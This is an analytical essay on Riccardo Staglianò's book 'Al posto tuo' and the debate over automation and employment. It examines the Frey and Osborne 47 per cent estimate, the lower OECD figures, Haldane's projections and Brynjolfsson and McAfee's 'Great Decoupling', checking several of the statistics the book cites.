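# Riccardo Staglianò's "Al posto tuo" and the international debate on automation and jobs

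## The book, its argument and its Italian audience

*Al posto tuo* ("In Your Place") is a book of reportage about automation and employment by the Italian journalist Riccardo Staglianò. The Turin publisher Einaudi released it in January 2016 with the subtitle *Così web e robot ci stanno rubando il lavoro* ("How the web and robots are stealing our jobs"). By then, economists and technologists writing in English had argued for several years over whether software would displace office workers as machinery had displaced farmhands. Three of their ideas reached a wide public: an estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk, the observation that American productivity kept rising after 2000 while employment stalled, and the prospect of an economy with little need for workers. Staglianò used all three, in the book or in later talks, and combined them with his own reporting from the United States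 and Italy.

### An enthusiast changes his mind

Staglianò was born in Viareggio in 1968 and writes for *il Venerdì*, the weekly magazine of the newspaper *la Repubblica*. According to Festival della Mente's *That place is gone* (2016), the programme page for one of his talks, he also worked for a time in New York for the monthly *Reset* and the daily *Corriere della Sera*, and taught new media at a university in Rome for ten years.

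In *Al posto tuo*, Staglianò (2016) credits the web with most of what had gone well in his career. In 1994 he was translating for *Reset* the column that Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, wrote for *Wired*. Three years later he published a short guide called *Circo Internet*. He was delighted by last-minute flights on Expedia, cheap books on Amazon and free songs on Napster. Later, though he cannot say exactly when, he began to connect these bargains with the travel agencies and bookshops closing near his home, and with newspapers that could no longer balance their accounts.

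Two effects of the web troubled Staglianò when he looked into it. It tends to produce winner-takes-all markets, in which one or a few firms capture nearly all the customers and income (his example is Google, with more than 90% of searches). The jobs that disappeared were also mostly middle-class ones, because a single lecturer can teach 100,000 students online and Instagram could run on thirteen employees. The same people therefore gained as consumers but lost as citizens. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told him in an interview that we like music to be free and are then scandalised when a friend who plays in an orchestra loses his funding.

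"Al posto tuo" is less angry than its subtitle suggests. Staglianò calls the book a lover's criticism of technology and describes himself as still an enthusiast. He thinks stopping technology would be impossible and undesirable, but he objects to the belief that nobody can steer it.

### The argument

Economists call the hopeful half of his story *compensation*, in which savings from automation create new demand and new jobs elsewhere in the economy. When a machine makes a product cheaper, buyers have money left over or the owner makes a larger profit. They spend or invest it, and other firms hire people to meet the new demand. The other half is *technological unemployment*, joblessness that arises because machines replace workers faster than anyone finds new work for them. Whether new jobs appear as fast as old ones disappear is an old dispute. David Ricardo came to accept in 1821 that machinery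 could harm workers, and Marx was critical of the theory of compensation.

Staglianò grants that new jobs used to make up for those lost to machines. Farm workers displaced by the plough eventually found work in factories, which the extra wealth from ploughs had helped to build. When machines took over the heavy work in factories, there were jobs in services. The book's back cover, which IRPET's *Presentazione del volume Al posto tuo* (2016) reprints, also says that people who lost manufacturing jobs used to find work in services. Staglianò argues that machines now do mental as well as manual work. A factory worker who tries a call centre finds that an algorithm already answers the phone, and the old professions are no safer, including doctors, lawyers, journalists, financial analysts and professors.

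Staglianò's next book, *Lavoretti* (2018), gives his briefest explanation of why this should happen now, after decades of office computers. He says the new element is machine learning, which lets software improve from examples, combined with the enormous amount of data that people's digital activity produces. Staglianò, who started out translating a column, gives the example of Google Translate, which went from ridiculous to surprisingly accurate after taking in billions of pages by the European Union's official translators.

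Even if software really can do much of what office workers do, and services therefore no longer take in displaced workers as they once did, other kinds of work still might. Compensation has never required anyone to know in advance where the new jobs will be, and a farmhand with a plough could not have described an assembly line. To reach his conclusion, Staglianò needs a claim about quantity and speed. The one on the back cover is that machines now move so fast that they destroy more jobs than they can create. The cover also gives a mechanism, which is that the cheaper machines become, the more expensive human beings look beside them. This is plausible for any single employer, but the claim about total jobs needs national statistics, which visits to automated workplaces cannot supply.

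The word "job" also causes difficulty, because machines usually take over *tasks*, the separate activities that make up a job, such as checking an invoice or calming a customer. What happens to the job depends on how many tasks remain, whether they are worth a salary, and what the employer decides to do with the freed hours. *IA, lavoro e trasformazione sociale* (Passerini and Seghezzi, 2026) still draws on a task-based framework to review the research on AI and work. Staglianò prefers to write about whole occupations. He calls IBM's Watson, then on trial at a New York cancer hospital, a "robot-oncologist", and the text generator of the Chicago company Narrative Science a "software-journalist". These names are memorable, but an oncologist does much more than choose treatments, and a reporter has to gather information before writing.

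Staglianò does not think that money alone would repair the damage, because he believes work gives people an identity as well as an income. He cites the social scientist Cristobal Young's finding that losing a job harms people more than divorce does. This is why he treats the problem as urgent and describes a future without work as a dystopia that we cannot afford.

### The ticket windows at Termini

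Staglianò flew at least 100,000 kilometres for the book, but he opens it at Termini, Rome's main railway station, a few hundred metres from his front door. Termini once had 24 ticket windows. He counts 16, with about a dozen self-service machines in place of the others and many more around the hall. Trenitalia, the state-owned train operator, told him there were 104 machines in all. A machine issues about 500 tickets a day on average, while a clerk issues about 200 in a shift. The machine can cost "some tens of thousands of euros" including maintenance, and the clerk costs at least twice as much every year. Staglianò then asks which of the two you would bet on if saving money were your only guide.

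These figures give no cost per ticket until one adds some assumptions. Let the machine cost €30,000, so that the clerk costs €60,000 a year; let the clerk work 220 shifts a year and the machine run every day. (The €30,000, the 220 shifts and the 365 days are assumptions made for this calculation, not Staglianò's figures.) Then:

- The clerk sells 200 × 220 = 44,000 tickets a year, at about €1.36 each.
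- The machine sells 500 × 365 = 182,500 tickets a year. If Trenitalia charges the whole €30,000 to a single year, that is about €0.16 each.
- If the same €30,000 covers five years, the machine's cost falls to about €0.03 a ticket.

The guess about the price hardly matters. As long as the clerk costs twice as much as the machine, the machine is about eight times cheaper per ticket, even in the single-year case. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because travellers with simple journeys use it while those with complicated ones queue for a person. But correcting for this would have to change the result eightfold to reverse it, so the example convincingly explains why a railway buys ticket machines.

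As an account of lost jobs it is much weaker. If the average of 500 holds for Termini, the 104 machines sell 52,000 tickets a day, as many as clerks would sell in 260 shifts. But the station's 24 old windows, staffed for two shifts a day (another assumption), would have provided only 48 shifts and sold 9,600 tickets. Either the machines did more than take over those clerks' work, by drawing sales from other places and serving additional travellers, or the average is too high for this station. Eight windows closed, but neither that figure nor the 260 shifts measures how many people lost their work.

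Staglianò asked what had become of the staff. Trenitalia told him that employees had come out from behind the glass to deal with customers directly. An official of the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, told him that they had retired and that nobody had replaced them. Staglianò does not settle which account is right, but he notes that the official believed there were only a quarter as many machines as there really were.

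The difference between the two accounts matters for Staglianò's thesis. According to the company, machines took over one task and the workers kept their jobs but did other tasks. The union said that jobs disappeared too, though Trenitalia dismissed no one, and that the losers were younger people it never hired, who could not have known they had lost out. It is unclear from either account where the savings went. If they went into cheaper fares or more trains, some compensation took place, perhaps far from the station. In early 2016, Staglianò forecast that Trenitalia would soon notice it had too many ticket sellers and start dismissing them.

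One detail in the scene counts slightly against Staglianò's argument. On the Sunday morning he describes, people were still queuing at the remaining ticket windows, and girls were hurrying among the machines, offering to help confused tourists in the hope of a tip. Helping strangers buy the right ticket had been part of the clerk's job, and some travellers still needed a person's help after machines had replaced some of the clerks.

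### Borrowed authority, and what was already in Italian

Staglianò states his thesis, then immediately says that it is not his own ("Non lo sostengo io", "I am not the one claiming this"). He writes that the alarm comes from the best economists in the world, "with different accents", but names none of them at that point. This is a natural approach for a reporter, and it presents the fear as respectable. It also makes the economists sound more united than they were, because they disagreed about, among other things, whether the trouble would last.

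Staglianò used the same method in his lectures. His slides, titled *Al posto tuo* and kept on the Università Cattolica's website, show the 500 and 200 tickets again, the bare figure of 47%, and several forecasts: five million jobs by 2020 from the World Economic Forum, seven million by 2025 from the consultancy McKinsey, and fifteen million from Andy Haldane of the Bank of England. The forecasts differ in source and date, and he gives no country for any of them, so an audience could learn little beyond their size. He closes with the words "serve la politica" (we need politics) and a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that automation would make the Depression of the 1930s look like a joke.

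Italians could already read Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, the two MIT researchers who did most to start the debate, before Staglianò's book appeared. Their first short book on the subject, *Race Against the Machine*, had an Italian edition by early 2014, when FIRSTonline's *Quando il lavoro lo fanno i robot* mentioned it as already translated. The 2018 date in Perlego's *In gara con le macchine* belongs to the second edition. FIRSTonline's *Race with machines* reproduces Giulio Sapelli's introduction for Italian readers. Sapelli drew nearly the opposite lesson from Staglianò's, arguing that the digital revolution needs more human work, of a more skilled kind, to bear fruit.

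The pair's longer book, *The Second Machine Age*, got attention in Italy within weeks of its publication in English. FIRSTonline published a translated article by the two and pointed its readers to a long interview in the *Corriere della Sera* of 16 February 2014. Feltrinelli's translation, *La nuova rivoluzione delle macchine*, followed in 2015, according to the author note in laFeltrinelli's *The Second Machine Age*. The bookseller Libreria Coletti describes the book's subject as a revolution that will this time mechanise mental work instead of manual work. Italians could therefore read the central idea of *Al posto tuo* in their own language the year before Staglianò's book appeared.

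Martin Ford, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, published *Rise of the Robots*, on the threat of a jobless future, in 2015, but il Libraio's *Il futuro senza lavoro* (2017) dates the Italian edition to 20 April 2017. Staglianò did not need the translation, but for the fifteen months before it appeared, his was the book for anyone in Italy who wanted that gloomier argument and did not read English.

### Who took it up

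An early response to the book came on 31 March 2016, in Ciccarelli (2016), *Anche i robot vogliono il reddito di base*, an essay in the online magazine *Doppiozero*. Ciccarelli quoted the book at length on white-collar workers, unpaid work and basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, with no condition of work or need). He was sympathetic but not convinced. He argued that robots may take posts and contracts, but that work as a human activity does not vanish, since there are people behind every platform and algorithm. He called forecasts such as the 3.5 million jobs at risk in road haulage suggestive and still to be verified. He also expected automation to bring other jobs, but few of them, badly paid and without protection, which is not what people usually have in mind when they argue that new jobs will compensate for lost ones.

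On 7 June the book was presented in Florence, in the palace of Tuscany's regional government. IRPET, the region's economic planning institute, scheduled Andrea Bonaccorsi, a professor of engineering management at Pisa, as discussant and Enrico Rossi, the region's president, to give the closing remarks. The same year Staglianò spoke at the Festival della Mente, a popular festival of ideas, where he began by asking the audience when they had last bought a train ticket at a counter or set foot in a bank. Staglianò writes in *Lavoretti* that he received many such invitations and kept meeting the same two objections, that machines have always taken jobs and that America was at full employment.

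Further to the left, the campaign group Noi Restiamo, which had formed over the emigration of young Italians, compiled a pamphlet of talks and articles by Centazzo, De Martin and colleagues. A footnote in the introduction refers readers to *Al posto tuo* as a journalistic survey of jobs at risk. For the general progress of automation, the activists cite Brynjolfsson and McAfee directly, in English. They were more cautious than Staglianò in their conclusion, saying only that new jobs might no longer make up for the old ones.

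Academic attention came later and was limited. Gosetti (2018), in *Guardare "dentro" il lavoro*, reviewed the book together with *Lavoretti* in the journal *Economia e società regionale*, and says he used the two volumes as a pretext for discussing changes in work. He approvingly quotes Staglianò on taking back the driver's seat. He sides neither with those who once again predict the end of work nor with those who expect things to go on as they always have, and he wants reliable data first. He prefers to treat technology as an "organisational variable" whose effects depend on how firms use it and on who holds power in the workplace. The ticket clerks of Termini would illustrate his point well, since Trenitalia's management decided whether to replace those who retired.

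A search for academic citations of the book may turn up a different Staglianò. Some Italian papers on automation cite "Piana, Staglianò, Odone e Camurri (2016)", which appears to be a computer-science article by a namesake.

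## Jobs at risk: the 47 per cent estimate

Staglianò's slides give no source for the 47% figure, but it is almost certainly the main result of *The Future of Employment* (2013), an Oxford working paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne. They estimated how much of American employment computers could technically take over, and concluded that about 47% of it was in occupations at high risk.

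Since 2003 many economists had divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine tasks, which do not. Driving through city traffic was a standard example of a non-routine task. In 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that the division no longer marked the limits of automation, because software with enough data could learn tasks that nobody knew how to reduce to rules. They therefore asked what obstacles to automation remained.

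Frey and Osborne identified three obstacles to automation, which they called engineering bottlenecks. Robots were poor at perception and manipulation, especially at handling irregular objects in cluttered places. Creative intelligence was hard to program because people cannot state precisely what makes an idea or a joke good. Social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others, was difficult for computers even when the conversation was only typed. They thought jobs that depended heavily on any of these abilities were safe for another decade or two.

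### From 70 labels to 702 scores

The estimate itself took five steps.

1. Frey and Osborne took their job descriptions from O\*NET, a database that serves the US Department of Labor. After matching it to the official employment figures, they had 702 occupations with about 138 million jobs.
2. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, with a 1 for automatable and a 0 for not. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They picked the occupations about which they felt surest.
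3. They described all 702 occupations by nine O\*NET ratings that stand for the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creativity. The other four are social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.
4. A statistical classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the ratings go together with the labels. It then gave each of the 702 a probability of being automatable.
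5. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3, and added up the people employed in each group. The result was 47% high, 19% medium and 33% low.

The classifier, a Gaussian process, gives every occupation a hidden score *f*, which can be any number, and assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. The formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means a probability of one half and a score of about 0.85 reaches the threshold for high risk. If an occupation resembles none of the 70, its score tends towards 0 and its probability towards one half.

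Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation that they had labelled automatable and one that they had not, it ranked the two correctly about 89% of the time. That is a good result, but it only measures how consistently the nine ratings can reproduce the experts' opinions. Nobody could check in 2013 whether those opinions were right.

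The classifier's estimates also contradicted some of the experts' labels. The experts had given waiters a 0, but the classifier gave them 0.94. Drivers of light delivery trucks had a 1 and came out at 0.69, just below the high-risk threshold. Frey and Osborne regard this as a strength of the method, since it can correct errors in the hand labelling. But it is hard to believe that the experts were wrong about waiters.

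### What the number leaves out

Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure is an estimate of *automation risk*, meaning whether machines could technically do a job, not a forecast that the job will disappear. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they write. They leave out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also leave out new jobs that could offset the losses, and say that they examine only the destructive side of technology. They give no date more precise than "perhaps a decade or two".

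Other passages do sound like forecasts. Frey and Osborne write that truck driving will soon be automated, and they suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with most workers in transport and logistics among the first to be replaced. Readers who took the paper as a prediction of mass redundancy had some basis for doing so.

Many took the 47% estimate as a prediction. The Italian newspaper article *Lavori da robot*, from about 2017, reported that 47% of American jobs "will be" automated within two decades and that this meant one worker in two would stay at home. Even the Oxford Martin School, Frey and Osborne's own institution, called the result a "startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019). According to the New Statesman, Barack Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England both adopted Frey and Osborne's method.

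Frey and Osborne's detailed results support *Al posto tuo* less well than their headline figure does. They found that risk was much lower in occupations with higher pay and more education. They expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers, whereas in previous decades jobs had disappeared from the middle of the pay range. Staglianò worries about the professional middle class, but Frey and Osborne put lawyers in the low-risk group, along with most jobs in health care, education and the media. They agree with Staglianò mostly about clerks, though not about all of them. Ticket agents and travel clerks score 0.61, which is below the high-risk threshold, so the 47% would not have included the ticket clerks at Termini, whose windows Trenitalia was already closing.

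### Fifteen million, and the other millions

The slides show the 47% and then three figures from well-known institutions. At least two of these four figures are the same warning, though the audience seems to be looking at four separate ones.

The fifteen million comes from *Labour's share*, a speech that Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, gave to Britain's Trades Union Congress in November 2015. Haldane describes Frey and Osborne's work, then gives the figure after the words "using this methodology". The Bank had applied their approach to British jobs. If their scores are too high, so is Haldane's total, so it cannot serve as independent support for their estimate.

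Haldane also added up the scores differently. If one occupation has 100 workers and a probability of 0.9, and another has 100 workers and a probability of 0.6, Frey and Osborne's rule counts everyone in the first and nobody in the second, which makes 100 jobs at risk. Haldane multiplied each probability by the number of workers, which gives 90 + 60 = 150. Frey and Osborne's 47% comes to about 65 million American jobs, whereas Haldane's figure is 80 million. For Britain, Haldane put only about a third of jobs in the high-risk group, but his total of 15 million jobs at risk was nearly half the number of people then in work.

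The speech was more cautious than the slide. Haldane said "up to" fifteen million jobs "could" be at risk, and the Bank of England's *Labour's Share* (2015), a press release about the speech, gives a horizon of several decades. He also told the unions that there was essentially no evidence of technology damaging jobs over the long run, and that projections like his might be far too pessimistic. But he thought this time could be different, so Staglianò had reason to cite him as worried.

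The figure of five million by 2020 is a forecast of actual job losses. In January 2016 the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, published a survey of large employers in fifteen major economies, projecting that about seven million jobs would go and about two million would appear by 2020, a net loss of roughly five million. This is less than a tenth of Frey and Osborne's 65 million, and it is spread over fifteen countries, so it does not confirm the 47% estimate. Staglianò credits the remaining figure, seven million by 2025, to the consultancy McKinsey. It is unclear from the slide whether these jobs are lost or merely at risk.

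Such borrowing was common in the debate. Il Bo Live, the magazine of the University of Padua, traces the most-cited numbers about automation to three studies, the first by Frey and Osborne. Other researchers applied the American scores to European countries, assuming that an occupation is equally automatable everywhere. One such study estimated that between 45% and more than 60% of European jobs were at risk, with the highest shares in the south.

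### Bookkeepers, one at a time

Five months after *Al posto tuo* came out, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a much lower estimate. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey in which workers report what they do at work. They matched the American respondents to Frey and Osborne's scores, estimated how the scores vary with tasks and other characteristics, and predicted a score for each worker. In the United States, 9% of workers scored above 70%. The average for 21 countries was also 9%, with national figures ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

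Bookkeeping clerks show where the two methods part. Frey and Osborne give the occupation a probability of 0.98. Since this is above 0.7, a hundred bookkeepers add a hundred jobs to the high-risk total. Arntz and colleagues looked at a survey of what American bookkeepers do and found that only 24 in a hundred work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The other 76 spend at least some of their time with colleagues or clients, which software finds harder than ledgers. Among shop assistants, whom Frey and Osborne put at 0.92, only 4 in a hundred work without such contact. (These shares illustrate the argument. They are not the proportions that the model places above 70%.)

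This is a serious objection to counting whole occupations, and Frey and Osborne had already conceded part of it when they wrote that their method ignores differences within an occupation. But a job does not always require everything people do in it. A bookkeeper may talk to colleagues all morning because the invoices are in a mess, and stop once software sorts them. Self-service tills replaced many cashiers even though, as Frey and Osborne point out, cashiers deal with customers face to face. The clerks at Termini talked to every traveller who came to the window, but this did not keep the windows open.

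The fall from 47% to 9% is also partly statistical. Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's scores, so they did not test whether the original 70 labels were right. The survey had only broad occupational codes, so each respondent matched several possible scores. Models fitted to such data tend to predict values closer to the middle than the original scores, and many jobs did move from the extremes to medium risk. Because the high-risk threshold is 70%, a job whose score falls from 0.75 to 0.65 is no longer counted in the headline figure, although little about the job has changed. The model also uses gender, income and education, so two people who do identical tasks can get different scores.

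In 2018 the OECD published a second estimate, by Nedelkoska and Quintini, in *Automation, skills use and training*. They too scored individual jobs and started from the Oxford experts' labels, but they used more detailed occupational codes and stayed closer to the original bottlenecks. They found that about 14% of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70%, which IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) puts at more than 66 million workers. Another 32% of jobs were between 50% and 70%, which brings the share with at least even odds to 46%. The closeness to the 47% that the study supposedly corrected is a coincidence, since both the countries and the threshold differ, but it shows how much of the dispute depends on the choice of threshold.

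The other half of Arntz and colleagues' criticism applies whatever threshold is used. They argue that even their own 9% is not a forecast of unemployment, because firms adopt machines slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere. They concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, though people with few qualifications would bear most of the burden of adjusting. To defend his claim that machines destroy more jobs than they create, Staglianò has to answer these three points, and he cannot do so with automation-risk scores.

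### Frey's second answer

Osborne and Frey returned to the subject in *Automation and the future of work* (2018), a month after the second OECD study. In the version published by the Institute for the Future of Work, they presented their 47% estimate alongside the 9% and 14% estimates and acknowledged that policymakers naturally had trouble making sense of such different figures.

Frey gives a fuller answer in *The Technology Trap*, a work of history published in Italian as *La trappola della tecnologia* (2020). In the preface, he repeats the 47% estimate and recalls that a well-known economist, whom he calls Bill, dismissed it because machines had also taken jobs in the Industrial Revolution and people had found other things to do. Frey agrees about the long run, but points out that it took about fifty years for the English middle class to share in the gains. Many of the workers whose skills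 lost their value, he adds, would have been better off if the factories had never come. In his view, the Luddites, who smashed machines, were right about their own interests, although later generations should be glad that they failed.

This moves the argument from the number of jobs to how long workers must wait for compensation. Compensation can work over a century and still come too late for a weaver or a 55-year-old ticket clerk. Frey says that his book is not a prediction, and that whether a society adopts a technology depends on choice and on who holds political power. He does not want to slow automation down. His position is close to Staglianò's, and it gives Staglianò a better argument than the 47% estimate does, because it does not require total employment to fall.

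### How the scores have fared

Frey and Osborne published their list more than thirteen years ago, so part of their "decade or two" can already be checked. *Behind the headline number*, a critical review of the estimate, compared the scores with changes in American employment by occupation between 2013 and 2018. It found that the scores added nothing useful to the older practice of ranking occupations by how much routine work they contain. It also criticised the experts' subjective judgement that certain occupations were fully automatable, the first step on which the rest of the estimate depends. Five years is a short test for an estimate with a horizon of up to twenty, but Frey and Osborne had expected the highest-scoring occupations to be automated relatively soon.

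Lorry drivers were the most vivid example for Staglianò and others. Ciccarelli reports in his 2016 essay that Staglianò warned self-driving lorries on American highways would put 3.5 million people out of work, and the same number appears, unlabelled, near the start of the slides. This is roughly the American trucking industry's own count of everyone who drives a lorry for a living, so the warning implies that all of them would lose their jobs, including the local delivery drivers whom Frey and Osborne had rated just below high risk. Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination on the threat of automation, spoke of a million truckers out of work in a passage that Frey quotes.

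Lorry drivers had not lost their jobs in large numbers by the middle of the 2020s. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million drivers of heavy lorries in 2015 and about two million in 2024. Driverless freight had only just begun. The company Aurora started commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with a handful of vehicles. Frey and Osborne gave heavy-lorry drivers a 0.79 probability of automation, and they may still prove right about what is technically possible. But it was wrong to infer from a working prototype that millions of redundancies would follow within a few years.

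Software meanwhile advanced quickly in areas where Frey and Osborne had expected slow progress in 2013. Their list gave computer programmers a 0.48 probability of automation and translators 0.38, and they thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative work in the coming decades. Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images, has been in wide use since late 2022 and does much of all three kinds of work. Creativity and typed conversation stopped being bottlenecks sooner than Frey and Osborne had expected, while people still do the roofing, which the list rated at 0.90. Frey and Osborne had underestimated machines in office work done at a screen, although critics had mostly accused them of overestimating what machines could do.

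In the Italian interview *Dobbiamo avere paura dell'intelligenza artificiale o no?* (2023), Frey later described AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one that has uses throughout the economy. Researchers now often measure *exposure* to AI, meaning how far its abilities overlap with the tasks of a job. An exposed worker may lose the job, or may keep it and work faster.

The two measures identify different groups of people. In a study of Italy, the foundation of the staffing company Randstad (2025) found the greatest automation risk among young men with little schooling, many of them foreigners, in sectors with much manual work. Those it identified as exposed to AI included highly specialised women with degrees, mainly in the north and centre of the country, and workers such as financial analysts and technicians. A staffing company has an interest in the subject, but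 one would expect this contrast from software that handles language better than objects. The people exposed to AI also include the professional classes Staglianò wrote about, whom the 47% estimate had largely excluded. His list of endangered professions has proved more accurate than the figure he used to support it, at least as a guide to which work machines would become able to do.

The older measure still survives. In June 2026, ten years after presenting *Al posto tuo* in Florence, Tuscany's planning institute, IRPET, published *Il rischio potenziale di automazione nel mercato del lavoro toscano*, a study of the region's labour market. It cites Frey and Osborne, and its title includes the phrase "potential risk".

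## Productivity without jobs: Brynjolfsson and McAfee

Staglianò turned to Brynjolfsson and McAfee for national evidence that machines were destroying more jobs than they created. The two argued in *Race Against the Machine* (2011), and at greater length in *The Second Machine Age* (2014), that digital technology makes a country richer while leaving many of its people behind. They called the extra wealth the "bounty" and the growing inequality the "spread".

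Part of the spread comes from skill-biased technical change. Computers took over routine clerical and factory work but made engineers, designers and analysts more productive, so employers wanted more of them and fewer of everyone else. In *The Great Decoupling*, an interview by Bernstein and Raman (2015), Brynjolfsson pointed out that American college enrolment doubled between 1960 and 1980. The growing supply of graduates should have pushed down their relative pay, but it did not fall, which suggests that demand for them was growing even faster.

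Digital goods also create winner-takes-all markets, because a perfect copy costs almost nothing and can reach anyone instantly. McAfee said that no robot would replace the cellist Yo-Yo Ma any time soon, but that he would not want to be the world's hundredth-best cellist. As machines get cheaper, firms spend more on equipment and less on wages, so income shifts from workers to the owners of capital.

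### How output can grow without jobs

Brynjolfsson and McAfee described the Great Decoupling in *How to survive in a tech-driven economy*, a short article published in The Christian Science Monitor in December 2012. For decades after the Second World War, American output, productivity, employment and typical incomes had risen together. From the end of the 1990s, they argued, jobs and incomes fell behind output and productivity. They called the gap "the jaws of the snake", an image borrowed from the economist Jared Bernstein.

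If hours per worker stay the same, output equals productivity multiplied by the number of workers. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 units, ten each, and new software raises productivity by 20%, to twelve each. What happens to employment depends on sales:

- If sales rise by 20%, to 1,200 units, the firm still needs 100 workers.
- If they rise by 32%, to 1,320 units, it needs 110.
- If they stay at 1,000 units, it needs about 83.

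For compensation to work, sales across the economy have to keep up with productivity. If employment stayed flat while productivity rose, output grew only as fast as productivity. We cannot tell from the equation whether the machines arrived too quickly or the customers had run out of money.

Pay can grow more slowly than productivity even when no jobs are lost. Labour's share of income is average pay divided by output per worker. If workers receive 60% of output, and productivity then rises by 20% while pay rises by 10%, their share falls to 60% × 1.10 / 1.20 = 55%. Brynjolfsson and McAfee claimed that both jobs and pay had fallen behind productivity.

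### The half that Staglianò borrowed

Staglianò singles out the year 2000 in *Al posto tuo*. In a passage on page 69 that Gosetti quotes in *Guardare “dentro” il lavoro*, he describes productivity and employment as two lines that run almost parallel until the "Grande Disaccoppiamento" (Great Decoupling), which Gosetti places in the early 2000s. After that, productivity keeps rising while employment falters and stays roughly flat. Staglianò writes that technology continues to make the remaining workers more efficient, but their number does not grow.

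He seems to be describing a chart that Brynjolfsson liked to show. MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* had described it in similar words in 2013, with the lines separating in 2000 and a large gap between them by 2011. The passage on page 69 covers only jobs and leaves out the other half of the Great Decoupling, the stagnation of typical incomes.

Staglianò begins his discussion of incomes with winner-takes-all markets, which he calls a little-studied cause of inequality, though economists had studied them for decades. Sherwin Rosen published a theory of superstar earnings in 1981, and Robert Frank and Philip Cook's *The Winner-Take-All Society* came out in 1995. Brynjolfsson gave figures showing that the top 0.01% of Americans increased their share of national income from 3% to 6% between 1995 and 2007. He also blamed tax cuts and the pay of executives at very large companies, which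 have little to do with the web.

Staglianò's own example, Google, concerns firms more than people, and later research supports it. In 2020 David Autor and colleagues published evidence that labour's share of income had fallen in the United States largely because sales had moved to "superstar firms", which spend a smaller share of their earnings on wages.

### Thirteen against 140,000

In the prologue of *Al posto tuo*, Staglianò compares Instagram's thirteen employees with its 300 million users, but the two figures come from different dates. Instagram had thirteen employees and about 30 million users when Facebook bought it in April 2012. It reached 300 million users at the end of 2014, when it was part of a much larger company.

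On the slides, Staglianò puts the 13 next to 140,000 without naming a firm. The larger number is almost certainly Kodak's workforce at its peak. *The Second Machine Age* also compares the two firms, but its figures are 15 and 145,300. Jaron Lanier's *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) uses 13 and 140,000, so Staglianò, who had interviewed Lanier, probably got the numbers from him.

The ratio is almost 11,000 to one, but the firms did different things. Kodak manufactured film, paper, chemicals and cameras. Instagram wrote an app, rented its servers from Amazon and relied on users to have their own phones. A fair comparison would add the people who make the phones and run the networks. Elsewhere in the slides, Staglianò reports that a single factory of Foxconn, the company that assembles iPhones, dismissed 60,000 such workers, equal to a good part of Kodak's workforce.

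Instagram did not destroy Kodak's jobs either. Kodak's workforce peaked in the 1980s, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, when Instagram was fifteen months old. The example still shows how few people may share the proceeds of a digital product. Facebook bought Instagram for a billion dollars, or about $77 million per Instagram employee.

A less famous pair of numbers on the slides supports Staglianò better. Citing the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American group that campaigns for local business, he compares what appear to be Amazon's 15 employees per $10 million of revenue and ordinary shops' 47. Because the revenue is the same, the comparison gives a reasonable idea of how much shop work the same spending supports, although it leaves out couriers who deliver Amazon's parcels for other companies.

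The last number in the slides is wrong as stated. Staglianò writes that 0.5% of workers are in firms founded after 2000. His source seems to be a study by Thor Berger and Carl Benedikt Frey, who found that about 0.5% of American workers were in *industries* that had not existed in 2000, such as video streaming. A restaurant that opened in 2005 is a new firm in an old industry. American firms less than ten years old employ well over a tenth of private-sector workers, so the true share is at least twenty times the slide's figure.

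Berger and Frey's actual result still supports Staglianò's argument, because it suggests that digital industries were not hiring on the scale of the last century's car factories. But it does not measure how far job growth in other industries makes up for the jobs lost. People who save money on flights and music may spend it in restaurants, creating jobs in an industry that is centuries old.

### How much of the optimism survived

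Brynjolfsson and McAfee were alarmed about the present but hopeful about the future. In a January 2014 article that FIRSTonline translated, they argued that the world was not ready to give up human labour. They wrote that people in the early twentieth century had also feared that electricity and the combustion engine would cause technological unemployment. But American companies invested in training, entrepreneurs built new industries, and a large middle class emerged. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted governments to repeat this with better schools, infrastructure, support for new businesses, more immigration and basic research. Brynjolfsson also urged firms to look for new things that people and machines could do together, which he called racing with machines.

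Staglianò kept the belief that people can steer technology. He writes that the web and robots, unlike earthquakes, are not unforeseeable natural events. Brynjolfsson similarly calls technology a powerful force but "not destiny".

Staglianò has much less confidence in education and enterprise than Brynjolfsson and McAfee do. In the prologue he calls on politicians and trade unionists to act, but he does not suggest that schools or new companies will bring the jobs back. His own examples give him reasons to doubt it. Education is supposed to be a remedy for job losses, but online lectures are eliminating jobs there too. Instagram was the kind of successful new company that Brynjolfsson and McAfee hoped for, but it employed very few people.

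### Doubts about the two curves

Within days of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's article, Pielke (2012) replied that the jaws of the snake had been open for more than thirty years. In the full column, The Breakthrough Institute's *It's Not About the Machines*, he recommends using total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain, instead of labour productivity. On that measure, he dates the break to around 1980.

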